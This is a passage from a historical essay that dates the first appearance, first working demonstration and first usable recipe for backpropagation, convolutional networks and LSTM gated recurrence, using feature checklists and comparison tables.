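Werbos's trouble with publication went on for years. He recalled that a 1978 article mentioned the technique, but the appendix explaining it was cut to meet a page limit. He also recalled that the energy department held back a report on a natural gas model, which he could publish only in 1988. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, corroborated one part of the story. He wrote later that Werbos had visited him in 1975 and lent him the thesis, which soon disappeared under other papers on his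 desk. Kanal wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned multilayer networks.

Werbos explicitly applied the method to networks in a paper that historians date to either 1981 or 1982, most likely because he presented it at a conference in 1981 and the proceedings came out in 1982. In the paper, he compared forward and backward propagation of derivatives, including how parallel computing would affect the comparison.

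### The papers of 1985 and 1986

In a 1995 interview, Rumelhart said he found backpropagation in 1982 by generalising the Widrow–Hoff rule. He pretended that the units were linear, worked out the derivatives, and then restored the smooth nonlinear activation functions. He and his colleagues barely used it for two years. He remembered taking slides for two talks to a meeting in 1983 and giving the one that wasn't about backpropagation.

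Hinton had several objections, which he described with some amusement in an interview in the mid-1990s. One was that the method could not break symmetry. If all the hidden units start with equal weights, they receive equal error signals, change by equal amounts and stay identical. Random starting weights solve this problem, which the *Nature* paper covers in a single sentence. Hinton also expected the network to get stuck in local minima, which are settings where every small change makes the loss worse although a much better setting exists elsewhere. When he tested backpropagation for an obscure relearning effect, the effect did not appear, so he lost interest.

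He turned instead to Boltzmann machines, a kind of network with random on-off units, and spent more than a year trying to make them work well. He then gave up and asked his students to program backpropagation, but none of them would, partly because they objected that real neurons don't send each other real numbers. He wrote the program himself in a weekend. His first test was to pass eight patterns through three hidden units. The weights did not form the binary code he expected, and he nearly abandoned the method before noticing that the error was zero.

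These recollections date from about ten years later and were polished by retelling. Still, Hinton had no obvious reason to invent a story that makes him look slow. The story is also evidence about what held the method back, because between 1982 and 1985 the group had an adequate computer and a correct algorithm but did not pursue it. Terrence Sejnowski, who built NETtalk and had seen the method in 1983, recalled that backpropagation ran about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine's learning rule.

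The group's first public write-up is *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), a technical report dated September 1985. It became a chapter of a widely read two-volume book in 1986. The chapter explains the need for hidden units with the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The two patterns that overlap least, both on and both off, therefore require the same answer, and no setting of the weights from input to output can produce it while also getting the other patterns right. One hidden unit is enough if it switches on only when both inputs are on and then subtracts 2 from the output's total. The chapter also notes that a simple learning rule was guaranteed to succeed on problems solvable without hidden units, but that nobody had an equally powerful rule for networks with hidden units.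 Backpropagation usually worked on such networks, but without that guarantee.

As evidence, Rumelhart and colleagues described a symmetry experiment in *Nature* in which the network reached a solution nobody had programmed. The weights from mirror-image positions in the input row ended up equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled out. On each side the weights were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows a different total, so only a symmetrical row could cancel out.

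The second experiment used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 12 relationships such as "aunt". Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps and then answered the other four correctly. Guessing among 24 names would get all four right about once in 330,000 tries, so the network had learned something general. But four cases are too few to show how reliable it was, since a network that was right only half the time would pass such a test once in sixteen. The hidden units are stronger evidence of generalization, because some had come to represent a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although the input contained none of these. The authors also reported that networks very rarely got stuck in bad local minima, and that adding a few connections usually provided a way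 around them.

They also credited David Parker and LeCun with independently discovering variants. LeCun's version appeared in the proceedings of the Cognitiva 85 conference, and Parker's also dates from 1985. So three groups published within months of each other, all several years after Werbos.

The table shows how the documents score. "Unclear" means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

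| Document | Hidden units | Loss | Exact slopes | One backward pass | Changes weights | Any graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley 1960, Bryson 1961, Dreyfus 1962 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Control settings | Not stated |
| Rosenblatt 1962 | Yes | No | No | No | By other rules | No |
| Amari 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Linnainmaa 1970, 1976 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
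| Ostrowski and colleagues 1971 | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Werbos 1974 | In outline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speelpenning 1980 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Werbos 1981–82 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parker 1985, LeCun 1985 | Yes | Yes | Variants | Variants | Yes | Unclear |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams 1985–86 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

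Linnainmaa was first with the general reverse mode, but almost no later work descends from his. Nearly everything that followed descends from the work of Rumelhart and his co-authors, who were not first. One can argue that Werbos was first and also that later work descends from his, on the view that network researchers took up the method after his 1982 paper, but there is little evidence for that descent. Rumelhart said he had not known that Werbos had worked on the method, and Baydin and colleagues report that Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it.

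### What counts as a usable recipe

The *Nature* paper contains a surprising amount of practical detail for four pages. For the symmetry task it gives the layout of the network, the step size (0.1), the range of the starting weights (−0.3 to 0.3) and the number of sweeps. It also gives a way to speed up learning, now called momentum:

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t − 1).

Each weight change includes a fraction α of the previous one, so with α at 0.9 a steady slope eventually produces steps ten times as large as they would be without it. The article did not come with a program, but if Hinton could write one in a weekend, a competent outsider could presumably do it in a few weeks.

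The paper gives no rule for choosing the range of initial weights in networks of other sizes. In a deeper network with six units in each layer, the same ±0.3 range would cause the error signal to shrink quickly. Each unit's error signal is a sum over six random weights, multiplied by a slope of at most 0.25, which leaves roughly a tenth of the signal at each layer and a hundred-thousandth after five layers. With a hundred units per layer, the same range passes on about four-tenths at each layer. An outsider would have seen one network learn and another fail without knowing why. In follow-up work on speech-like patterns, Plaut and Hinton found that the speed of learning depended strongly on the shape of the error surface, but this finding offers little practical guidance.

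"Efficient BackProp", a 1998 chapter by LeCun and three colleagues, collected existing practical advice. It recommended centring and rescaling the inputs, shuffling the examples, using a curve symmetrical about zero, and setting the spread of the starting weights to 1/√n for a unit with n incoming connections, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio refined the rule for starting weights to account for the backward pass as well. Around the same time researchers adopted rectified units, which output zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise. Their slope is 1 when they are active, so the factor of 0.25 no longer applies.

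One can therefore defend 1986, 1998 or 2010–12. One argument for the latest date is a 2009 report by Bengio, cited in *Predictive accuracy of recommender algorithms* (2024), that backpropagation was ineffective in networks of more than two layers. Against this, Schmidhuber reports in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that his team used "good old backpropagation" to reach an error rate of 0.35 per cent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The team ran it on graphics processors with distorted copies of the training images. A 2006 system that prepared its layers with a separate training stage had reached 1.2 per cent. The team's result weakens the claim that deep networks needed special preparation, but it doesn't show that the 1986 instructions were enough, because the team had far more computing power and another quarter of a century of know-how.

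The definition of backpropagation requires only one hidden layer, so networks with eight are a poor basis for dating its recipe. For shallow networks, 1986 looks right. By the middle of 1987 backpropagation was the most popular learning algorithm for multilayer networks, which would be hard to explain if outsiders could not make it work. NETtalk was of practical size for its day, but it is poor evidence of an outsider's success, because Sejnowski had learned the method from Rumelhart in person. Eric Wan, who had no part in the 1986 work, won an international pattern recognition contest with backpropagation in 1993. But he could draw on seven years of other people's experience, so the upper end of the range has to stay at 1998.

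### The record for backpropagation

The best single year for the first appearance of backpropagation is 1974. Werbos's thesis contains the general backward pass, uses it to fit a model and discusses neural networks. For a reader who finds section 5.5.1 too sketchy, 1981–82 is the better date. The 1970 date is for the reverse mode, and using it for backpropagation leaves out three of the five items.

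The working demonstration dates from 1985. Rumelhart, Hinton and Sejnowski all remembered earlier runs, but the September 1985 report is the earliest document that describes successful training and clearly meets the whole definition.

| Field | First appearance | Working demonstration | Usable recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best date | 1974 | 1985 | 1986 |
| Date range | 1974–1982, or 1967 if Amari's derivation passes | September 1985, with remembered runs from 1982–83, or 1967–68 if Amari's passes | 1986–1998 for shallow networks, 2010–2012 for deep ones |
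| Candidate | Werbos, *Beyond Regression* | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, ICS Report 8506 | The same three authors, *Nature* article and book chapter |
| Features | 5/5 on a generous reading of section 5.5.1, otherwise 4/5, lacks hidden units | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Task | None with a neural network | Small logical problems such as exclusive-or | Symmetry and family trees, later text to speech |
| Computer | None found | None found | None found |
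| Language | English | English | English |
| Publication status | Doctoral thesis | Technical report | Journal article and book chapter |
| Readership | Very small until Parker found Werbos's work in the 1980s | The authors' research circle, then readers of the book | Most researchers on multilayer networks by mid-1987 |
| Source of the date | Date of the thesis; the claim to 1971 is a recollection | Title page of the report | Received 1 May, accepted 31 July, published 9 October 1986 |

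## Dating convolutional networks

All the candidate inventors of the convolutional network had a network, whereas most of the candidates for backpropagation lacked either a network or a way to compute its gradients. The documents for the convolutional network date from 1979 to 1989, and the networks they describe differ in how they learned and whether they processed images or sound.

### Six features on a small image

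A strict checklist for the method has six items:

1. Each unit in the lower layers reads only a small patch of the layer below, its local receptive field.
2. Units at different positions share the same weights.
3. Resolution falls on the way up the network (downsampling).
4. At least two such stages follow one another.
5. Backpropagation trains the weights of every stage.
6. The input is two-dimensional.

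A layer of 16 units that each read a whole image of 6 × 6 pixels needs 16 × 36 = 576 weights. Restricting each unit to its own patch of 3 × 3 pixels reduces that to 16 × 9 = 144, and sharing the same weights among all the units reduces it to 9.

Suppose the nine weights are −1, 2, −1 in every row. A unit centred on the line outputs 6, a unit one pixel to either side outputs −3, and a unit whose patch misses the line outputs 0. If the line is in the third column of the image, each row of the 4 × 4 response map is −3, 6, −3, 0. If the line moves to the second column, each row is 6, −3, 0, 0. The network detects the line in both places after learning only one detector.

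Downsampling could then keep just the largest number in each 2 × 2 block of the map. Both maps shrink to the same grid, with 6 and 0 in each row, so the next stage receives the same input in both cases. Moving the line to the fourth column would change the grid, so one stage tolerates only small shifts. Each further stage increases both this tolerance and the area that a unit covers. A second-stage unit that reads the whole 2 × 2 grid indirectly covers all 36 pixels, and with several first-stage maps it could detect a combination, such as a vertical line that meets a horizontal one.

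Weight sharing needs one addition to backpropagation. The backward pass finds a slope for the weight at each position p, and the slope for the shared weight is their sum,

∂E/∂w = Σₚ ∂E/∂wₚ,

so every copy changes by the same amount. For sound, the filter slides in one direction only, along the time axis, and the rest works as before.

Specialists do not require all six features. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, name local receptive fields, shared weights and, "sometimes", subsampling, and they apply the term to speech as well as images. Law (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks*, requires only convolution in at least one layer. If we test the list by removing one feature at a time, only the first two are certain to stay. But a lag has to compare the same method at both ends, and AlexNet had all six features, so the full list is right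 for a lag that ends with AlexNet's win. A lag that ends with a speech product could drop the last feature.

### A network that learned without errors

Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, wanted to understand how the brain recognises patterns. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed that "simple" cells in the visual cortex detect a feature at one spot and pass their signals to "complex" cells, which are less sensitive to its exact position. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) stacked three pairs of layers on this plan. In each pair, a layer of S-cells detects features, and a layer of C-cells responds whenever at least one S-cell in a small area responds strongly.

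Fukushima arranged the S-cells in planes, and all cells in a plane have the same incoming weights, shifted to each cell's position. The sizes he gives imply about 1.1 million adjustable excitatory connections, but because weights are shared, there are only 29,400 separate values. The planes shrink from 16 × 16 cells in the first S-layer to a single cell in the last C-layer. Fukushima's network therefore has five of the six items.

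The missing item is backpropagation. When a pattern appears, the network compares the S-cells that look at roughly the same place and picks the one with the strongest response, with at most one winner per plane. It then strengthens each of the winner's incoming connections by

Δa = q × c × u,

where u is the signal that the connection carried, c is a fixed factor that falls with distance from the centre of the patch, and q sets the speed of learning. All other cells in the winner's plane receive the same change, and planes without a winner stay as they were. In this way each plane comes to specialise in one feature. Nobody tells the network which pattern it is looking at, so it has no loss function and no error to send down.

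In his simulation, Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, at random positions. Afterwards each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared and even when somewhat distorted. The network also learned to separate X, Y, T and Z, which have parts in common. With all ten digits it succeeded only if he adjusted the parameters properly and presented the patterns skilfully, and small deviations had a critical effect. He gave examples of distorted digits that the network recognised, but no error rate on a separate test set.

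Fukushima presumed that more than 24 planes per layer would have solved the problem with ten digits, but wrote that he had not tried it because his computer lacked the memory. This is rare evidence from the time that a hardware limit prevented an experiment. It does not show that the larger network would have worked, because without an error signal, nothing steers the planes towards the differences that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Memory was also not the only obstacle. According to Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024), Fukushima had little interest in scaling the neocognitron up to bigger data sets. This eventually put him at odds with NHK, which wanted applications, and he resigned in 1988.

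Historians usually date the neocognitron to 1979 in Japanese and 1980 in English. The journal received the English article on 28 October 1979. The article cites a Japanese technical paper from earlier that year and a paper for an international conference in Tokyo on 20–23 August 1979. Fukushima labelled his Japanese papers "in Japanese" but did not label the conference paper that way, so an English description probably existed by August 1979.

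### Telling T from C

*Learning Internal Representations*, the book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, contains a small convolutional network that is easy to overlook among the chapter's logical problems. The network was trained to distinguish a T from a C at any position on a grid and in any of four orientations. Each letter consists of five squares, and the two differ by only one square. The hidden units formed their own grid, and each received input from a 3 × 3 patch. To make learning independent of position, the three researchers added up the weight changes that backpropagation gave for all the hidden units and applied the total to each unit.

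Training produced several solutions after about 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the set of eight patterns. In the most common one, every hidden unit was on unless part of a letter fell within its patch. A T sticks out further than a C, so it switches off 21 units while a C switches off 20. That difference alone is enough for the output unit to distinguish the letters.

This network has local fields, shared weights, two-dimensional input and training by backpropagation. It lacks downsampling and a second stage, so it scores 4/6. Under Law's definition, the first convolutional network with backpropagation dates to 1986, or to 1985 if the technical report that preceded the chapter already included the experiment. The argument against that date is that a single stage can't build larger features out of smaller ones, which the networks of 2012 did with photographs.

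### Speech and letters in Japan

Alex Waibel developed the time-delay neural network for speech in 1987 while working at the ATR laboratories in Japan. Its input is a sequence of short slices of sound. A unit in the first hidden layer takes input from a few neighbouring slices, using the same weights at every moment, and a second layer processes the first layer's output in the same way. The network can therefore recognise a consonant without needing its exact start time. Backpropagation trains every layer. The convolution is one-dimensional, and the network adds up evidence over time at the end but does not downsample between layers.

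One of Waibel's networks had about 18,000 connections but only 1,800 free weights. Training took 18 days on an Alliant mini-supercomputer, and he suggested building large networks from smaller ones trained separately. So within two years of the 1986 papers, people using backpropagation were already designing networks to limit training time.

The remaining Japanese candidate is Wei Zhang, who in 1988, with three colleagues, described a network for recognising letters. In an August 2025 timeline, reproduced on OKX's trending-posts page *Trendaavat aiheet*, Schmidhuber credits Zhang's group with applying "modern" two-dimensional convolutional networks with backpropagation to character recognition. Later summaries describe the design as a simplified neocognitron that kept the convolutional connections and a fully connected last layer. If they are right, it had no downsampling. Someone who reads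 Japanese could check this, and the number of stages, in the 1988 conference paper.

A heading in Schmidhuber's 2014 survey dates backpropagation for convolutional networks to 1989, but his 2025 timeline gives 1987 for one dimension and 1988 for two. The survey lists 888 references, and Schmidhuber has long tried to recover neglected work, so if he still gave 1989 in 2014, few other people outside Japan can have known of an earlier claim for images.

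### The postal digits of 1989

Yann LeCun joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey after working on backpropagation in Paris and Toronto. His group there wanted to read handwritten ZIP codes on American mail. Its previous system also used convolutions, but people had designed the filters by hand. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that learned its filters through backpropagation. The group used 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Postal contractors had already found the ZIP codes and separated the digits, and the group rescaled each digit to 16 × 16 pixels.

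The network has two convolutional layers with 12 feature maps each, then 30 fully connected hidden units and 10 outputs. The filters are 5 × 5 pixels. They move two pixels at a time, so each convolutional layer halves the resolution and the network needs no separate downsampling layer. The following counts show where weight sharing matters.

| Layer | Connections | Free weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 19,968 | 1,068 |
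| Second convolution | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Fully connected hidden layer | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 64,660 | 9,760 |

The two convolutional layers account for nine-tenths of the arithmetic but little more than a third of the weights. Training took three days on a Sun workstation and made 23 passes through the data. The network then misread 0.14 per cent of the training digits and 5.0 per cent (102) of the test digits.

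LeCun and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with one layer of 40 hidden units, each connected to the whole image. It had 10,690 weights, about as many as the convolutional network, but it misclassified 8.1 per cent of the test digits. That was about 60 more errors than the convolutional network made on the same 2,007 digits, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison suggests that the layout of the network mattered, not just the number of weights. The test is imperfect because the convolutional network also had more layers and did six times as much arithmetic per digit.

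Post offices care less about the error rate than about how many digits a person still has to read. To reduce mistakes to 1 per cent of the digits it accepted, the convolutional network had to reject 12.1 per cent of the test digits, and the ordinary network 19.4 per cent. If rejections were independent, the convolutional network would accept all five digits of a ZIP code about 52 per cent of the time, and the ordinary network about 34 per cent. The group chose the rejection thresholds on the test digits, which makes both networks' results look somewhat better than they would be in service.

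*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a conference paper by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues from the end of the same year, described a network with separate layers for averaging and downsampling. It had more connections (98,442) but only 2,578 free weights. The error rate on the test set fell to 3.4 per cent, but most of that improvement came from adding 700 printed digits to the test set. All the errors were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on those was about 4.6 per cent. A more meaningful gain was the fall in the share of handwritten digits that the network had to reject, from 12.1 to 9 per cent.

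In *Deep Neural Nets*, an essay about rerunning the 1989 network on a modern laptop, Karpathy writes that it was, to his knowledge, the earliest real-world application of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation. That depends on how one classifies NETtalk, which came several years earlier. The 1989 network is the earliest demonstration of a convolutional network on images to include published data, a separate test set and an error rate.

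LeCun had reported experiments on simpler digit images earlier in 1989, in a chapter called "Generalization and Network Design Strategies", and the postal network directly extends one of the chapter's designs. The chapter does not change the year, but it suggests that the group tried the idea on a small problem before using three days of computer time on a large one.

### How much the Japanese work was known abroad

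Two of the three Japanese candidates reached LeCun's group. The 1989 journal article cites Fukushima's 1980 paper for the principle that a network should keep approximate information about position while it builds up complex features. In the conference paper, LeCun and colleagues describe their alternating layers as "reminiscent of the Neocognitron" and name backpropagation as the notable difference. For weight sharing, both papers cite the 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who note in a footnote that Fukushima had used a similar procedure. His work therefore reached Bell Labs both directly and through that chapter, in each case from his English article.

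The journal article cites Waibel only to compare network size and training time. The group pointed out that his network was smaller than theirs and had taken 18 days to train, while theirs took "only" three. The conference paper does not cite him. Neither paper cites Zhang, whose 1988 description appeared in Japanese in the proceedings of an applied physics society. Zhang published an English article in 1990, a year too late to influence the postal network.

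Language thus explains little about what happened to the neocognitron, although it may explain much about what happened to Zhang's work. Fukushima's difficulty was that his readers had other interests. Durham University recounts that when he visited the United States in 1968, he found few researchers who sympathised with his brain-centred approach, and many mistook his work for "medical engineering". The visit took place 11 years before the neocognitron, so it is weak evidence of how Americans received that network. By the late 1980s, the people best placed to build on the neocognitron were citing it.

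### Two choices that decide the date

The documents score as follows.

| Document | Local fields | Shared weights | Downsampling | Several stages | Backpropagation | Two-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima 1979–80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waibel 1987 | Yes | Yes | Only at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
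| Zhang and colleagues 1988 | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun and colleagues 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the definition doesn't require backpropagation, the first convolutional network was Fukushima's in 1979, regardless of the other criteria. If it does, the first was Waibel's in 1987, provided that networks for one-dimensional signals count. Excluding those leaves Zhang's in 1988, or LeCun's in 1989 if downsampling is also required. LeCun and Bengio later described downsampling as optional, which slightly weakens LeCun's claim, because Zhang's earlier network probably meets their definition.

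Whether the definition requires backpropagation matters most, since that moves the date by eight to ten years. A good argument for leaving it out is that "convolutional network" names an arrangement of connections, which can be trained in other ways. Schmidhuber takes this view when he credits Fukushima with the basic architecture. Fukushima's date is the right one for a history of network design. But measuring a lag from that date to 2012 compares unlike things, because AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a different learning rule from the neocognitron's. There is no reason to expect that a very large neocognitron, trained with Fukushima's rule on the graphics processors of 2012, would have matched AlexNet.

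Counting networks for one-dimensional signals changes the date by only a year or two. Waibel's network clearly shows that researchers could combine shared weights, several layers and backpropagation by 1987. Going from one dimension to two was a small step by then, because the T and C experiment had already used shared weights in two dimensions with a single layer.

### 1989, 1998 or 2012 as the usable recipe

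The postal network meets the standard of practical size for its day, because the US Postal Service was paying contractors to work on the same mail. The 1989 article gives the size of every layer, the range of the starting weights (inversely proportional to the number of incoming connections), the activation function, the loss function and the number of training passes. Training requires only a workstation. The trained network ran on a commercial signal-processing board in a personal computer and read 10 to 12 digits a second, including the time to capture the image with a camera.

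But the article states that it leaves out which maps in the first layer feed which maps in the second, though the conference paper prints these connections for its own network. The group also used a special version of Newton's method, described elsewhere, which adjusts the step size for each weight. LeCun and colleagues considered its main benefit to be reliable convergence without much adjustment, so an outsider who used plain gradient descent would have had to do the adjusting. They ran everything on a simulator that LeCun and Léon Bottou had written, and concluded that such work needs flexible software for designing networks. A determined outsider could perhaps have succeeded in 1990, but no report of one is known.

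In 1998 LeCun, Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner published "Gradient-based learning applied to document recognition", which describes a network called LeNet-5. Neural Networks and Deep Learning, an online textbook, calls it the seminal paper that established the modern subject of convolutional networks. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 free weights and misread roughly 1 per cent of the test digits in MNIST. The four researchers made MNIST public, so anyone could train the network on the same 60,000 examples and check whether the result matched. According to Law, AT&T used LeNet-5 to read bank cheques in the 1990s, which made convolutional networks one of the first commercial successes of neural networks.

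The cheque readers show that the method worked in practice, but not that outsiders could use it, because the people who built them had invented the network. Better evidence comes from groups elsewhere that later wrote their own versions for graphics processors. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, a 2011 report from IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, mentions versions from 2006 and 2009. Patrice Simard, who co-wrote the 2006 version, had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so the 2009 version by Rafael Uetz and Sven Behnke is the safer example of outside use. All these groups had much faster machines than readers of the 1998 article did, which limits what their success shows about the article.

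The case for a later date is that digits are small, grey and centred, unlike most pictures. The IDSIA report describes a flexible program that trained large convolutional networks in days instead of months, which let the group compare many designs. Their network, DanNet, was named after Dan Cireșan, who worked with Schmidhuber. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2021), Schmidhuber says that DanNet won four computer vision contests in a row, the first on 15 May 2011, and that no pure deep convolutional network had won such a contest before. He is describing his own laboratory's work, but contest dates are easy to check. He says the group's main conference paper reached vision researchers in July 2012, and AlexNet followed in December. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also released their program, so other laboratories did not have to write their own fast code for graphics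 cards.

For colour photographs, the recipe therefore dates from 2011 or 2012. Using that date for the whole method would mean basing the standard of practical size on the method's eventual success. Of the earlier dates, 1998 is tentatively the better choice, because by then the description was complete, the data were public, and the method had been in commercial use for years. A single letter or laboratory report from the early 1990s showing that somebody unconnected with Bell Labs had got good results from the 1989 papers would be enough to move the date back by most of a decade.

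### The record for convolutional networks

| Field | First appearance | Working demonstration | Usable recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best date | 1989 | 1989 | 1998 |
| Date range | 1988–1989 for the full list, depending on Zhang's design | 1988–1989, likewise | 1989–1998 for characters, 2011–2012 for photographs |
| Date under a looser definition | 1979 without backpropagation, 1985–86 with a single stage, 1987 with one-dimensional input | The same years, each with a small task | Not applicable |
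| Candidate | LeCun and colleagues, *Neural Computation* | The same article | LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, on LeNet-5 |
| Features | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Task | Postal digits | 9,298 postal digits, 9,760 free weights, 5.0 per cent test error | Handwritten digits and bank cheques |
| Computer | Sun-4/260 workstation | Sun-4/260, three days | One processor of a Silicon Graphics server |
| Language | English (Zhang in Japanese, with an English article in 1990) | English | English |
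| Publication status | Journal article | Journal article | Journal article |
| Readership | Neural network and character recognition researchers | The same | Outside groups by 2009 at the latest |
| Source of the date | Journal volume | Journal volume | Journal volume |

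## Dating gated recurrence

Gated recurrence has fewer rival inventors than backpropagation or the convolutional network, because a small group of researchers in Munich and Lugano wrote most of the early documents. Its date is still uncertain because they developed the method in stages between 1991 and 2005, and the name "long short-term memory" covers several of those stages.

### A signal that fades

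If the error signal in an ordinary recurrent network loses just a tenth of its size at each step back through the sequence, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 of it remains after 100 steps. The correction for an input from 100 steps ago is then about 34,000 times weaker than the correction for an input from one step ago. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) point out in *Long Short-Term Memory* that a higher learning rate does not help, because it enlarges both corrections equally. If the signal instead grows by a tenth at each step, it becomes almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and the weights may swing back and forth.

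A factor of 0.9 was optimistic for the networks of the time. The factor for a single connection is the weight times the slope of the unit's curve, and the slope of the usual S-shaped curve is at most 0.25. Reaching 0.9 therefore takes a weight of at least 3.6, and any weight below 4 makes the signal shrink. Larger weights generally don't prevent the shrinking either, because they push the unit towards the flat ends of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

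A memory cell avoids this by adding to its content instead of recalculating it at every step. In the modern form, the cell's content c and its output h at step t are

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ).

Here f is the keep gate from the introduction, which specialists call the forget gate. (The name is misleading, since a value of 1 means that the cell forgets nothing.) The input gate i multiplies the new material g, a number between −1 and 1 computed from the current input and the previous output. The output gate o multiplies the content on its way out, after the function tanh has squeezed it to between −1 and 1. Each gate is a small unit of its own. For the forget gate,

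fₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b),

where x is the input, σ is the S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights W and U and the constant b, called the bias. The other two gates have the same form with their own weights.

If the cell contains 2, the forget gate is at 0.9, the input gate is at 0.5 and the new material is 0.4, the cell's new content is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2. With the output gate at 0.1, the rest of the network receives only about 0.1. In the backward pass, the error signal inside the cell is multiplied by the forget gate's value at each step, so a forget gate at 1 passes it on undiminished.

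This gives a checklist of four items:

1. The network carries a state from step to step with a weight at or near one.
2. Multipliers control what enters, stays in or leaves that state.
3. The network learns from data when to open and close them.
4. One of them is a forget gate, which can erase the state.

The first three items are essential. Specialists' usage makes the fourth, the forget gate, optional, because they use the name LSTM for the 1997 network, which did not have one. But the version with a forget gate is the one that "everybody is using today", according to *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber's (2019) account of his own group's work. A lag that ends with the speech and translation products of the 2010s therefore has to start when all four items were in place.

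### What existed before 1991

Both main ingredients of gated recurrence existed separately. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams discussed sigma-pi units in the book chapter that contains the T and C experiment. These units multiply inputs together before adding the products, so one input can block another by being zero. The units provide multiplicative control but do not preserve a state for a long time.

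Michael Mozer provided the state. His units changed slowly, according to an adjustable time constant r:

yₜ = r × yₜ₋₁ + (1 − r) × new material.

With r = 0.99, a unit holds its content well, but a single input can change it by at most 0.01, and later inputs soon blur that small change. To store something quickly and then hold it, the unit would need a lower r while storing than afterwards. Mozer's constants did not change with the input, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber note that they had to be tuned externally for long lags.

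### The gates in the 1991 thesis

Sepp Hochreiter wrote his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich under Schmidhuber's supervision. Accounts of the thesis usually mention two achievements. *Five Months in Munich* (akmaier, 2026), a commentary on Schmidhuber's history of that year, credits it with the analysis of vanishing gradients and with self-connections of weight 1.0 that prevent gradients from vanishing. Schmidhuber also cites these self-connections to support his claim that residual networks descend from this work. On akmaier's description, the thesis would have only the first item on the checklist.

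Hochreiter (1991) describes an input gate, though not by that name, in his German thesis *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, submitted on 15 June 1991. He first showed that a unit with a fixed connection to itself can pass back a constant error only if it is linear, and he chose a weight of 1.0 for that connection. He then noticed that every later input would disturb the stored value. To prevent this, he introduced a *Gewichtungseinheit*, or weighting unit, whose output multiplies whatever is about to enter the linear unit. The weighting unit takes its input from the rest of the network or from units that represent the time, and backpropagation trains its weights.

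Hochreiter compared the arrangement to a sigma-pi unit, except that the weighting unit does not multiply the part of the signal that the linear unit sends to itself. He considered gating that connection, as a forget gate would, but left it alone to keep the error flow constant.

Later in the same chapter, he added a second weighting unit for the output and let several linear units share one pair of gates. He called the result a memory module and wrote in his conclusion that it still needed testing. The same arrangement appears in the LSTM papers as a "memory cell block".

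It is less clear whether any experiment used the input gate. In the main test, the network read a or z, then 100 other symbols, and then had to output 1 if the first symbol had been a and 0 if it had been z. Hochreiter ran this 65 times in three versions and counted a run as a failure if the largest error stayed above 0.40. Three runs failed, and the others usually took between 4,000 and 5,000 sequences. His list of the network's units does not include a weighting unit. However, he begins the next part of the chapter by explaining that "until now" the memory unit has consisted of a linear unit and a weighting unit, which implies that the tested network had one.

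The thesis therefore scores 3/4 as a description and lacks the forget gate. It probably demonstrates gating. Hochreiter wrote in it that he shared Sun SPARCstations with higher-priority jobs, that some runs took up to a week, and that limited computing time prevented him from comparing algorithms as fully as he wanted.

### Long short-term memory, 1995 to 1997

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber issued a technical report called "Long Short-Term Memory" in August 1995. Schmidhuber mentions that the work failed peer review the same year. The report went through several revisions. In version 3.0, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, describe the same cell as in the journal article that followed in 1997, with an input gate, an output gate and a self-connection fixed at 1.0. Its content follows

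cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ,

which is the modern equation with the forget gate stuck at 1.

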